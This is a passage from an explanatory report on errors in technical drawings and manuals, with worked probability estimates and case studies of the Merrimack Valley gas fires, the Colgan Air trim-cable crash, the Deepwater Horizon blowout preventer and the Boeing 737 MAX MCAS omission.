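| Chaparro and colleagues, 2002 | 377 US technicians at firms that agreed to take part | Technician's impression | 54% "rarely" or "never" find errors in text | Unknown |
| Hobbs and Williamson, 2000 | Australian technicians | Technician | 67% had been misled | Unknown |
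| Rogers and colleagues, 2008 | 879 voluntary change requests at four manufacturers | Change request | 10.5% concerned incorrect information in the text | Unknown |
| Tan and colleagues, 2022 | 918 of the most popular GitHub projects | Reference, document, project | 3.9%, 19.2%, 28.9% outdated | 3.9% |
| Tan and colleagues, 2022 | 1,879 of Google's GitHub projects | Reference, document, project | 2.7%, 9.7%, 5.4% outdated | 2.7% |

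None of the nuclear or aviation counts gives a reliable error rate per statement, because nobody recorded how many statements were right. The software study recorded this, but only for one kind of statement and one kind of error.

### Choosing a starting figure

An overseer could reasonably start by assuming that a few percent of the statements in a document are wrong if nobody has checked it recently. This estimate is a judgement that relies heavily on the software study, whose figures may be too high or too low.

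These figures may be too high because the program sometimes flagged references that were still useful. Tan and colleagues wrote to 15 actively maintained Google projects about apparent errors. Four agreed, four called the reports false alarms and seven had not replied when the paper appeared. In one disputed case, developers had removed a setting from the code, but people with several versions of Python installed still needed the instruction that mentioned it. If half of all the flags were false, the 3.9% would drop to about 2%, but eight replies are too few to establish that.

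The figures may also be too low, because the program only detected names that had disappeared. If a function keeps its name but now deletes a file it used to copy, the documentation is dangerously wrong, but the program would not detect the error. It also could not read images, which would be a serious limitation for an overseer who works mainly from drawings.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to a physical plant. A nuclear operator controls its drawings more strictly than a volunteer controls a project's introductory page, but a programmer can search all of the code for an old name in seconds, while an engineer may have to open a cabinet or dig a hole to check a drawing.

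An overseer should raise her estimate if people have modified the system without reissuing its drawings, or if an earlier search found problems. A plant's age may be a weaker reason to raise it. In 1997, US reactors licensed before 1975 reported an average of 6.1 design-basis issues each, compared with 3.6 for those licensed after 1984. She should lower the estimate if someone has recently compared the document with the equipment. A clean operating record is not a good reason to lower it, as the diesel generators' drawings show.

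The same caution applies to figures for refineries, gas networks and industrial control networks. A report on damage to buried pipes counts the places where someone dug and hit something, so it misses wrong maps of ground where nobody digs. It also includes some strikes that happened because the digger never looked at the map. In a control network, an inspector who looks for each device on an inventory will discover which devices are gone, but will not discover a modem that nobody listed. An error rate based on that method could be close to zero even if the network has an unknown connection to the outside world.

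An overseer who hears that "5% of our process diagrams are wrong" should ask 5% of what, how many items people checked, how they chose them, and whether they looked for things missing from the diagrams. If a supplier of inspection software cannot answer, she should ignore the figure. Any count made at her own site by a known method is a better guide than a published percentage from elsewhere.

### What a 2% error rate does to a plan

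A rate of 2% sounds low, but a plan usually depends on many facts. Suppose an engineer is planning to isolate a pump for repair. She relies on documents for which breakers feed it, which valves close off each pipe, which way each valve turns, where the drain leads, and so on, up to 30 facts. If 2% of documented facts are wrong and the errors are independent, each fact has a 0.98 chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are right is

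0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

If a plan relies on 30 facts and 2% of such facts are wrong, the plan will contain 0.6 wrong facts on average, and there is a 45% chance that it contains at least one. That chance falls to 14% if 0.5% of facts are wrong, and rises to 70% at Tan's rate of 3.9%. For a 95% chance that all 30 facts are right, no more than about one fact in 585 could be wrong. None of the counts in the table is close to sufficient to show that level of accuracy.

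A wrong fact doesn't always cause harm. If only 2% of errors were dangerous, as the Fermi count might suggest, and the 30 facts were a random selection from the plant's documents, the chance of a dangerous error among them would be just over 1%. But the engineer chose these facts because the job depends on them, so errors in them are more likely to be dangerous. A wrong wire tag that would be minor elsewhere in the plant may kill her if it is on the wire she is about to cut. The chance that her plan contains a dangerous error is probably between 1% and 45%, and she can reduce it most by checking the facts on which someone's life depends.

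### When errors cluster

The calculation assumed that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong fact does not make another more likely. In practice, a single unrecorded modification can make a dozen statements on the same sheet wrong, and a draughtsman who copies from an old drawing also copies its errors.

The software figures suggest that outdated references cluster strongly in certain documents. The popular projects had about 21 references per document. If every document had exactly 21 and outdated references were spread at random, about 56% of documents would contain at least one. Only 19.2% did, and those averaged more than four outdated references each. Part of this gap arises because documents differ in length, and longer ones tend to contain more errors. In Google's projects, 9.7% of documents were outdated, but they were concentrated in only 5.4% of projects.

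Design-basis issues were also concentrated in a few reactors. Six of the 110 US reactors accounted for about 28% of the issues in the 1997 reports, compared with 5% to 6% if the issues had been spread evenly. The NRC also found that the number of issues appeared to rise with its inspection effort, so some of those six may simply have been inspected more.

Suppose the average is still 2%, but all of the errors are in one drawing out of every ten, and 20% of the facts in those drawings are wrong. The chance that all 30 facts in the engineer's plan are correct then depends on which drawings she took them from.

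| Where the 30 facts come from | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 30 different drawings, one fact each | 55% |
| Three drawings, ten facts each | 76% |
| One drawing | 90% |

The average number of wrong facts is 0.6 in every row, so clustering makes a flawless plan more likely but puts more errors in the plans that do go wrong. If the engineer takes all 30 facts from one bad drawing, she can expect six of them to be false. She would probably notice that something was wrong, but perhaps not before work had started.

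If errors were independent, finding one wrong fact would be no reason to doubt the next. In the clustered example, one wrong fact proves that the drawing is bad, which raises the chance that any other fact on it is wrong from 2% to 20%. She should therefore stop using that drawing for the plan until someone has compared it with the equipment, rather than just correct the entry and carry on. Real drawings do not divide so neatly into perfect and bad, but an error is still a reason to suspect the facts around it.

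Clustered errors also make backups less reliable. Suppose the engineer closes two valves in series, so that the second will hold if the drawing is wrong about the first. If errors are independent, the chance that the drawing is wrong about both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If both valves come from the same drawing in the clustered example, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 250. Checking a second document may not help, because it may repeat the first one's error, as IMCA's breaker schedule did. A pressure gauge between the valves and the pump would give her evidence that does not depend on either document, if she has confirmed where the gauge is connected.

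## Planning and carrying out work from drawings and manuals

A plan can fail because it omits a connection, even if everything in it is correct. Anyone who changes or repairs part of a system needs to know what that part is joined to, what depends on it and how the system should behave afterwards. In Massachusetts in 2018, a gas engineer worked from maps that left out a vital pipe, and fires broke out in three municipalities. In 2003, an aircraft crashed off the Massachusetts coast after mechanics replaced a cable that the aircraft's manual illustrated incorrectly.

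### How a gas regulator measures pressure

*Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how workers in Lawrence shut off an old cast-iron gas main on 13 September 2018, and two pressure regulators half a mile away then released high-pressure gas into the network.

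Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, ran the network. Gas entered it at about 75 pounds per square inch (psi), and 14 regulator stations reduced the pressure to about 0.5 psi, the level that household appliances use. Houses on a low-pressure network do not need their own regulators, so the stations were every customer's main protection against excess pressure.

A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself to keep the pressure beyond it steady. It measures that pressure through a sensing line, a small pipe that joins it to the main. When households burn more gas, the pressure in the main falls and the valve opens wider. When the pressure recovers, the valve closes a little. Each station had two regulators in series, a "worker" that controlled the pressure and a "monitor" as a backup, each with its own sensing line.

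This works only while the sensing line measures the gas that the regulator supplies. Columbia Gas laid a new plastic main in 2016 and joined it to the cast-iron one, but the sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station stayed on the cast iron. Gas could flow between the two mains, so the regulators still received a correct reading.

That changed when the workers closed and cut the bypass pipe between the mains, which left the old main without a gas supply. The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review (Urgent)* (2018), issued two months later, put the initial fall in the old main's pressure at about a quarter of an inch of water, or 2% of the normal level. The regulators opened further in response, but the extra gas went into the new main and could not raise the pressure in the old one. The reading kept falling, so the valves kept opening until they were fully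 open. The monitor gave no protection because its sensing line was also on the old main.

Investigators later tested the regulators and found that they worked as designed. The workers had followed their instructions exactly, and they had completed 12 earlier connections on the project with the same kind of instructions. This connection was the first that included abandoning the cast-iron main.

### What the field engineer's plan left out

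Columbia Gas gave its workers a package of drawings and step-by-step instructions for each planned job. It prepared no package for moving the Winthrop Avenue sensing lines, and the South Union Street packages did not mention sensing lines.

The field engineer who wrote the plan relied largely on the company's geographic information system (GIS), a computerised map of the network. He could also consult drawings of the pipes inside the regulator stations. Neither the GIS nor the drawings showed the sensing lines. He told investigators that the Measurement and Regulation department, which maintained the stations, had maps of these lines, but that he did not know whether his own department could see them. After the accident, NiSource gave the NTSB a list of the places where it kept such information.

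| Record | Where NiSource kept it | Sensing lines |
|---|---|---|
| GIS map | Central electronic system | Not shown |
| Drawings of the station's piping | Regulator station | Not shown |
| Valve book, files of past work, closed project files | Lawrence Operations Center | Included where applicable |
| Maps older than the GIS | Lawrence Operations Center | On some maps |
| Electronic copies of closed project files | A separate database | Included |
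| Regulator books | Measurement and Regulation technicians' vehicles | Included |

The field engineer worked at the Lawrence Operations Center, so by NiSource's account some of the missing information was in his own building, but it may have been harder to find than its list implied. A supervisor in Measurement and Regulation told investigators that only the newest stations had drawings of their sensing lines, and that his staff often could not help people locate the other lines "because we don't know where they are". He had also found that the department's old books, which employees were no longer supposed to keep, were sometimes more current than the new drawings.

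In 2015, after a crew narrowly missed a sensing line while digging, NiSource had already warned employees that breaking or otherwise interrupting such a line would make a regulator open and could cause a catastrophe. The field engineer had received training on this notice. But its rule to consult Measurement and Regulation covered only digging within 25 feet of a station, and the workers were more than 2,000 feet away. That distance is a sensible measure of the risk of hitting a sensing line with a digger, but not of the risk of shutting off the main that the line is attached to, because the main may run for miles.

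Several people seem to have known that the lines had to move. In October 2016 the local construction leader told Measurement and Regulation by email that his team would "eventually" move them, but the recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. A contract inspector said in an affidavit that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the matter in more detail later. The field engineer said that he had brought up sensing lines with Measurement and Regulation and had come away believing his department didn't need to do anything more. Affidavits made after a disaster are weak evidence of what people said years earlier, and NiSource did not require employees to record such conversations. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone wrote a work order.

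NiSource attributed part of the failure to the city's long suspension of the work, during which nearly all the project staff changed. The NTSB rejected this explanation because the same plan would have caused the same accident two years earlier. The staff changes would have mattered less if the plan had included the relocation as a step and kept the old main in service until someone had signed off on that step.

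### Three signatures and no objection

Before construction, Columbia Gas put its plans through a constructability review, in which people other than the designer look for errors, conflicts and omissions. Reviewers signed the South Union Street plans in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017. The form required signatures from engineering and construction, but a signature from Measurement and Regulation was optional, and nobody from that department signed.

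The project engineer decided whether the department needed to see a plan, and he believed this one did not affect the department. This arrangement could not work when it was most needed, because an engineer who overlooks a sensing line has no reason to consult the people who would have told him about it.

The construction leader who had written the 2016 email signed all three times without objecting that the relocation was missing. Managers who approved the project told investigators that they did not examine every step. The only trace of the December 2017 review is a set of new signatures on the January form, so the reviewers may not have read anything.

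One person, an 18-year-old, died when a house exploded and a chimney fell on the vehicle they were in. Twenty-two people went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, destroying at least five homes, and officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave the area. Most customers did not get their gas back until mid-December.

The NTSB named weak engineering management as the probable cause, because Columbia Gas had not adequately planned, reviewed, sequenced and overseen the project and had abandoned the main without first moving the sensing lines. The network's inadequate protection against excess pressure also contributed. Missing records were therefore one part of a larger failure to plan.

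In its urgent recommendations, the NTSB told NiSource to make its records "traceable, reliable, and complete", to have all applicable departments review each plan, and to monitor gas pressure during such work with people ready to shut the system down. It also called for management of change to assess the risks of each modification. NiSource produced the missing map in less than eight months. By May 2019 it reported that it had located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and added them to the GIS.

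The NTSB also wanted a licensed professional engineer to approve and seal gas plans, and before the end of 2018 Massachusetts made this a legal requirement for risky work. The case for this measure is less convincing. Two managers who were licensed engineers had already approved the South Union Street project, although neither was in direct charge of it or had to seal the drawings. Sealing plans makes an engineer personally answerable for them, which may encourage more careful reading, but the engineer could still be missing a map.

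The recommendation to the federal pipeline regulator may do more. The NTSB asked the regulator to require protection that no single error could defeat. A device that limits the pressure independently of the sensing lines would protect customers even when the map is wrong. The NTSB called a 1977 accident in El Paso, Texas, nearly identical. A gas company there isolated a cast-iron main with the sensing lines still attached and overpressured the service lines of more than 750 customers.

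### A drum drawn backwards

On 26 August 2003, a Colgan Air Beech 1900D, a small airliner, took off from Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Albany without passengers. It was the aircraft's first flight since mechanics had replaced a cable in its elevator trim system. The aircraft crashed into the sea within three minutes, killing both pilots.

The elevator is the hinged surface at the tail that raises or lowers the nose. Small tabs on its edge hold it in position so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. The pilot adjusts the tabs by hand with a cockpit wheel that turns a drum. A cable about 55 feet long wraps around the drum, and both ends run back under the cabin floor to turnbuckles, threaded connectors that join them to other cables in the tail. The end that leaves the front of the drum trims the nose up, and the end that leaves the back trims it down. If the ends are swapped at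 the drum, the wheel works in reverse.

The NTSB's *Factual Report* on the crash found that Raytheon, the manufacturer, had drawn the drum backwards in the maintenance manual, so that the nose-up cable appeared to leave from the back. The error affected only the drum, according to CASA's *Elevator Trim System* (2003), a directive from Australia's aviation regulator. A slot fitted the drum to the drive in only one position, so a mechanic could not install it backwards but could wrap the cable around it the wrong way.

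Two details should have made it difficult to reverse the cables. A mechanic who copied the drawing would have had to ignore its arrow labeled "FORWARD AS INSTALLED". The cable ends also had opposite screw threads, so each fitted only its own turnbuckle. However, a mechanic who started with the ends reversed at the drum could still make both fit by crossing them once on the way to the turnbuckles. Pieces of cable from the wreckage indicated that the front cable had ended in the right turnbuckle instead of the left.

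The job had begun with a routine inspection, when a technician found that two trim actuators, the devices that move the tabs, were worn. He replaced them without removing the elevators, contrary to the manual, and without keeping the cables under tension, which the manual did not mention. The cable came off the drum, jammed and kinked. The day shift removed the drum and left no notes, as neither the manual nor the airline required any. Two lead technicians fitted a new cable that night.

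The manual's written instructions included a lead wire. Aerossurance's *Crossed Cables*, an account by an aviation consultancy, explains that a mechanic ties this wire to the old cable before pulling the cable out. The wire then lies along the old cable's route and can guide the new cable in, so the mechanic copies the route from the aircraft rather than from a drawing. The technicians thought the lead wire was unnecessary and instead marked the topmost pulleys with a "T". Following the written instructions would have made a crossed cable less likely, regardless of what the drawing showed.

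### Why nobody stopped the flight

In October 2003, investigators deliberately misrouted the cable on another aircraft at Raytheon's factory in Wichita. Turning the wheel nose-up moved the tabs nose-down, and turning it nose-down moved them nose-up. The electric trim moved the tabs in the correct direction, but the wheel turned the wrong way. The electric motor is in the tail, beyond the turnbuckles, so it moves the tabs without going through the misrouted cable.

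Colgan's technicians and inspector said they had run the manual and electric trim several times after the repair and everything had worked. The flight recorder held no data from such a check, but they could have run the trim on a power supply that did not feed the recorder. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) gives a likelier explanation than lying, which is that people without a detailed procedure can watch the tabs move through their full range without noticing that the direction is wrong. The chapter on replacing the cable contained no such procedure and did not refer to the chapter that did. According to Aerossurance, the technicians had devised their own test.

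The pilots also had a chance to find the fault. Their checklist for the first flight of the day included the electric trim, but the NTSB found no record that they completed the checklist. Most of the relevant items concerned whether the switches and the cut-off worked. A pilot who ran the electric trim and looked at the wheel could have seen it turn the wrong way, but the items that the NTSB quotes did not tell anyone to compare the wheel's movement with the trim command. Completing the checklist would therefore have made the crew more likely, but not certain, to find the fault. The maintenance log mentioned the new cable in the same entry as the flight recorder, but the captain discussed only the recorder.

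After take-off the captain reported a trim problem and told the first officer to roll the trim back. The recorder shows the trim moving further nose-down, faster than the electric motor could drive it. Investigators found the cockpit wheel set well towards nose-up and the trim actuators near full nose-down.

Raytheon added a manual trim check to the manual on 12 September 2003 and issued a corrected drawing in the following weeks. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Raytheon Aircraft Company Beech Models 1900, 1900C, and 1900D Airplanes* (2003) made it compulsory in the United States to correct the trim procedures. In Australia, CASA had operators mark the faulty figure with a pen and insert the new one, which was crude but corrected the copy a mechanic would use.

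### Whether the drawing excuses the missed checks

An airline manager could reasonably object that blaming a drawing excuses people who skipped the work that would have exposed its error. The NTSB's findings give this objection some support. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Misrigged Elevator-trim Cable Cited in Raytheon Beech 1900 Loss-of-control Accident* (2005) reports that the NTSB identified the probable cause as the improper replacement of the cable and the inadequate functional check that followed. The NTSB listed the drawing as a contributing factor, along with the crew's failure to follow their checklists.

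It is unclear whether the drawing misled anyone. Both technicians said it had not confused them, and Aerossurance notes that it had been in the manual since 1984 and that, according to Raytheon, nobody had reported a problem with it. But a person who believes a wrong drawing does not feel confused, and technicians often leave errors in manuals unreported. Nobody has established how many times mechanics had used the drawing to fit a cable.

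Two other events illustrate how a check after installation can catch errors, provided someone performs it. In October 2003, a mechanic at another airline, CommutAir, reinstalled a Beech 1900's trim wheel incorrectly and skipped the functional test that the FAA had just made compulsory. The NTSB concluded that the test would have revealed the mistake. AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, reported that Raytheon then warned operators about another misleading illustration in the manuals, this time of a rudder-trim cable. An operator had discovered the error after installing a cable and finding that the tab moved opposite to the command.

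Two cases are a small sample, but they support the NTSB's ranking. A good check can catch a wrong drawing, a mechanic's carelessness or a faulty part, while a correct drawing prevents only the first. The objection is wrong if it treats the document and the missed check as competing explanations. One of the manual's faults was that its cable chapter included no check, and an inspector cannot easily enforce a procedure that the manual omits.

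Poor manuals may also encourage people to skip steps. The NTSB cites a 2002 survey by Chaparro and Groff in which only 18% of mechanics thought their organisation's manual described the best way to do a job, and 62% had used methods they considered better. An airline that wants its mechanics to follow the manual needs to make sure it describes good methods. The technicians are still responsible for leaving out the lead wire, and Raytheon is still responsible for the drawing.

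### List every connection to the part

A planner should first list everything connected to the part that will change, including whatever measures it or takes commands from it. For each connection, she can then ask what would happen if it were lost. Engineers call the formal version of this exercise a failure modes and effects analysis, and the NTSB concluded that one would have identified the error in Lawrence.

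The plan for South Union Street thoroughly covered the pipes that carried gas to customers, but omitted two small pipes used only to control the pressure for all of them. Planners tend to miss such connections if they follow only the main flow of gas, water or electricity, or look only at the area around the work site. When making the list, they should trace each pipe or cable to its end, however far away that is.

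The work plan should also state when each connection has to move. The sensing lines could safely stay on the old main until it was closed, so the plan needed to require moving the lines before closing the main.

At Colgan, the connections were visible on the aircraft until people took it apart. Once the cable had come off and the day shift had removed the drum, the night shift had only the manual and their own knowledge to work out which end belonged at the front. A photograph taken before the work began would have shown the drum's original orientation.

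### Ask who else holds records

The planner then needs to find out who else knows about the items on the list, starting with the people who maintain the equipment at the far end of each connection. In Lawrence, that was Measurement and Regulation. The field engineer says he asked them, so the failure may have been that nobody wrote down the answer.

A useful question is specific and in writing, such as "Which sensing lines are on the cast-iron main, and who will move them before we close it?" The reply belongs in the work package, where it will still be available after the people involved have left. If the reply is "We don't know where they are", the lines exist and work must wait until someone has found them, by a walkdown if necessary. Planners should not treat that reply as confirmation that there are no lines to find.

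Colgan's technicians could also have consulted their colleagues on the day shift, who had handled the drum, or another chapter of the same manual, which contained the trim check they needed. No cross-reference pointed to that chapter, so a mechanic who finds no test at the end of a procedure should search the rest of the manual before inventing one.

### Compare the text with the picture

Words and drawings often come from different people, and a conflict between them is a warning that one is wrong. In the Beech manual, the arrow and the drum conflicted within a single figure. A cable routed as the figure showed would also have needed an extra crossing to reach its turnbuckle, which was a second warning. A mechanic who has to force or reroute something to make it match a drawing should suspect the drawing before continuing.

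NiSource's documents conflicted less obviously. Its 2015 notice explained that regulators depend on sensing lines, while the station drawings and the GIS showed regulators without any. Someone who compared them could have worked out that the drawings were incomplete, since those regulators could not control the pressure without a sensing line.

Agreement between text and picture is weak evidence that they are accurate, since both can be wrong, as IMCA's drawing and breaker schedule were. When they disagree, the reader should check the equipment rather than choose the version that suits the job.

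### Specify a check that could fail

The last step is to write down, before work starts, a functional check that would give a different result if the document were wrong. Many checks would give the same result either way. The demonstration in Wichita shows which checks would have exposed the misrouted cable.

| Check of the elevator trim | Cable correct | Cable reversed | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
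| Turn the wheel and confirm that the tabs move | They move | They move | No |
| Run the electric trim and watch the tabs | Correct direction | Correct direction | No |
| Run the electric trim and watch the wheel | Turns as commanded | Turns the opposite way | Yes |
| Turn the wheel nose-up and note which way the tabs go | Nose-up | Nose-down | Yes |
| Turn the wheel fully nose-up and read the indicator | Reaches the nose-up limit | Stops near 3 units | Yes |

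Repeating an uninformative check does not help. Suppose 2% of documents like this one are wrong, and a check passes a fraction *m* of the wrong ones and all of the right ones. After a pass, the chance that the document is wrong is

0.02*m* / (0.02*m* + 0.98).

If *m* is 1, as when someone only watches the tabs during an electric test, the chance is still 2% however many times the system passes. If *m* is 0.05, it falls to about one in 1,000. (The figures are invented.)

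The gas workers also ran an uninformative check. They told a manager that they had confirmed normal pressure throughout the low-pressure system before they removed the bypass. But the two mains were still joined, so the pressure would have been normal whichever one the sensing lines were on. A more informative test might have been to shut the Winthrop Avenue station first, if the other stations could meet demand, then isolate the old main, release its gas and read the pressure in the sensing lines. A fall would have shown that the lines were still on the old main, and with the station shut, no open regulator could have done any harm.

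The expected result of a check must come from a source other than the doubtful document. A mechanic who uses a backwards drawing to work out which way the tabs should move will pass a cable installed backwards. The system's purpose is a better guide, because turning the wheel towards "UP" must move the tabs in the direction that raises the nose. The instruction should state that the tab's trailing edge moves down to raise the nose, because an observer at the tail could easily expect it to move up.

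An elevator check also requires someone to observe both the cockpit control and the elevator. An accident earlier in 2003 killed all 21 people aboard another Beech 1900D, flown by Air Midwest, after a mechanic had set its elevator cables so that the elevator could move down only about half as far as it should. The mechanic tested his work by moving the controls from the cockpit with nobody watching the tail, and the inspector moved the elevator by hand at the tail, so neither compared the control's movement with the elevator's. The NTSB describes a proper check as one mechanic pushing the control wheel fully forward and pulling it fully back while another measures the elevator's movement. Under Raytheon's revised procedure, the elevator passes only if it travels 20 to 21 degrees up and 14 to 15 degrees down.

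The NTSB asked the FAA to require a complete check of this kind after maintenance on every critical flight system. Aerossurance reports that the FAA took 12 years to answer the part concerning manufacturers, that the resulting policy covered only future aircraft designs, and that the NTSB classed the response as unacceptable. Manuals for older aircraft may therefore still lack a final test, leaving the planner to write one.

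## Acting in an emergency when the documents may be wrong

Columbia Gas and Colgan Air could have paused their work to check a doubtful drawing without harming anyone. In an emergency, the harm continues while people check, so an overseer has to decide whether a check is worth the delay.

Responders to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 worked from drawings that did not match the equipment. In 2018, the manual for Boeing 737 MAX pilots left out an automatic function. At the Ginna nuclear plant in New York State, the operator entered a wrong threshold in the table staff would use to classify an emergency.

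### What the rams do

The oil company BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean. On 20 April 2010, gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people, and the rig sank two days later. The well's blowout preventer stood on the seabed, 5,000 feet down. It was a stack of large valves meant to close the well if the crew lost control of its pressure.

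Some of those valves are rams, pairs of steel blocks that hydraulic pressure pushes together from opposite sides. A variable bore ram closes around the drill pipe and seals the gap outside it, but leaves the inside of the pipe open. A blind shear ram cuts through the pipe and seals the whole well. *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012) compares it to a massive pair of scissors. A test ram holds pressure from above so that a crew can test the equipment over it, but it cannot hold back oil and gas pushing up from below.

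### A socket connected to the wrong ram

Three weeks after the explosion, Representative Bart Stupak described BP's attempt to close the variable bore ram (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, transcript of *Inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon Gulf Coast Oil Spill*, 2010). BP spent a day trying to close it through an underwater control panel, which has a socket for operating the ram. When the attempts failed, BP investigated and learned that the socket was connected to a test ram, so the responders had been closing a ram that faced the wrong way.

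After the accident, BP asked Transocean for drawings of the blowout preventer, but the ones it received did not match the structure on the seabed. BP told the committee that it wasted many hours working out the difference. The Associated Press (2010) reported that BP vice-president Harry Thierens told federal investigators in August that it took 12 to 24 hours to get the right drawings of the changes. According to Neftegaz.ru, a trade news site, he said he was "quite frankly, astonished that this could happen".

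Transocean and BP disagreed about whether BP knew of the modifications. At the House hearing, Representative Michael Burgess summarised their chief executives' Senate testimony from the day before. Steven Newman of Transocean had said that his company made the changes in 2005 at BP's request and expense, while Lamar McKay of BP America had said that BP was not aware of them. Mark Hay, Transocean's subsea supervisor, later testified that he had helped make changes in 2004 and 2005 and was unsure whether BP knew about all of them.

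Newman and McKay could both have been sincere, because one BP department could have ordered and paid for the work, and five years later everyone on the response team may have been unaware of it. Responders could have used an invoice to establish who paid, but not to find out where the socket led.

Thierens's testimony suggests that correct drawings existed, since BP eventually got them. If so, Transocean had recorded at least some of the changes, and part of the failure was that the responders first received the wrong set. Burgess also asked Newman whether Transocean had told BP about a labelling discrepancy on the device. A label that repeated the drawing's error would have made the drawing seem correct, as IMCA's breaker schedule did.

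Stupak gave his account early, in an opening statement rather than as a witness, and the transcript is preliminary. The Associated Press instead described the change as one to the device's locking mechanism. But Transocean's own spokesman, Lou Colasuonno, accepted that there was a "plumbing issue" and that responders had to find the correct port, so the central fact is not in dispute.

Transocean also said that crews had tested the blowout preventer on 10 and 17 April and found it functional. According to a BP document that Stupak cited, however, crews did not typically test the emergency systems once the device was on the seabed. A crew could have operated every ram successfully from the rig's panel without learning anything about a socket that only an underwater vehicle uses.

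### Whether the lost day changed the outcome

Thierens considered the lost time critical. Colasuonno replied that the plumbing did not affect how the blowout preventer worked on the night of the accident, that an underwater vehicle reached the correct port within 24 hours, and that BP then took several more months to shut down the well.

The first part of his reply is irrelevant because the delay came after that night, but the rest is stronger. If responders had the correct port within a day and the well kept flowing, the variable bore ram did not stop the flow even when they could reach it. The ram could have sealed only the gap around the pipe, so stopping oil rising inside the pipe would have required another barrier.

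That barrier was the blind shear ram, and the companies later disputed in court when it closed. According to *Gavels in the Gulf*, Oil & Gas IQ's trade-press account of the trial, Transocean argued that an automatic emergency system fired the ram during the accident, but that the rushing fluid had buckled the pipe and pushed it off-centre, out of the blades' reach. The other parties mostly held that poor maintenance had disabled the automatic system and that the ram did not fire until an underwater vehicle triggered it two days later.

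The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in a draft report that the pipe probably buckled in the first minutes of the blowout. Earlier investigators had assumed it buckled days later, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. How much the lost day mattered depends largely on which account is right.

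| When the pipe buckled | When the shear ram fired | Could faster work by responders have sealed the well? |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | During the accident | No, the ram had already failed |
| First minutes | Two days later | Probably not, since the pipe was already out of reach |
| Days later | Two days later | Possibly, if they had fired the ram while the pipe was still straight |

Even in the last row, the day spent on the wrong ram mattered only if it delayed work on the shear ram. The lost day probably made no difference to the spill, because there were other obstacles to closing the well. Underwater vehicles lost hydraulic pressure when they tried to operate the shear rams, and responders who injected dye into the fluid found a large leak at a loose fitting.

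The responders could not have known that at the time. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper, calls the work of killing the well a five-month effort, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days before a new cap stopped it. With so much at stake, a small loss of opportunity is expensive. If a day's delay lowers the chance of sealing such a well by one percentage point, its average cost is 0.01 × 87, or almost another full day of oil. (The one point is invented.)

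### An automatic function missing from the manual

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. During manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

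MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

Neither Boeing's crew manual nor the training for pilots moving from older 737s explained MCAS. Boeing expected pilots to treat any unwanted movement of the stabiliser as a runaway, a known fault with an existing procedure in which the crew moves two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set the training requirements. Those staff had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual because they believed it worked only in a rare high-speed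 manoeuvre.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard. The stabiliser did not move as a pilot might expect in a runaway, because it stopped whenever the captain trimmed and then started again.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they moved the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely, although they knew no more about MCAS than the next crew did. But they left both the cutout switches and the stall warning, which had shaken the control column for most of the flight, out of their maintenance log entry, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

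Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both warned that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. Neither named MCAS, which Boeing told airlines about in a separate message a few days later.

On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure struck Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people aboard died. This crew did move the cutout switches, but by then MCAS had already tilted the stabiliser far towards nose-down and the aircraft was flying very fast. The air pushed so hard on the stabiliser that the pilots could not turn it back with the hand wheel. Electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The November bulletin had mentioned only in a note that crews could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting it off.

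Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), in its final report on the Lion Air crash, listed the missing guidance on MCAS as one of nine contributing factors. The others included reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, a miscalibrated replacement sensor, gaps in the maintenance log and the crew's own coordination. The NTSB (2019) found that Boeing's tests of how pilots handled an MCAS movement did not include the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. The NTSB agreed but objected that they had given too little weight to the crew's performance.

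The omission of MCAS from the manual matters less than the system's design. Even a perfect manual would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down in response to one bad sensor, and the second crew died although their airline had received a warning. The pilots on the flight before the Lion Air crash recovered without a description of MCAS, but they depended heavily on luck, since they had a third pilot in the cockpit, which is unusual. A description would have explained to the Lion Air captain why the stabiliser stopped and restarted, and given him a reason to use the cutout switches sooner.

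### The wrong threshold at Ginna

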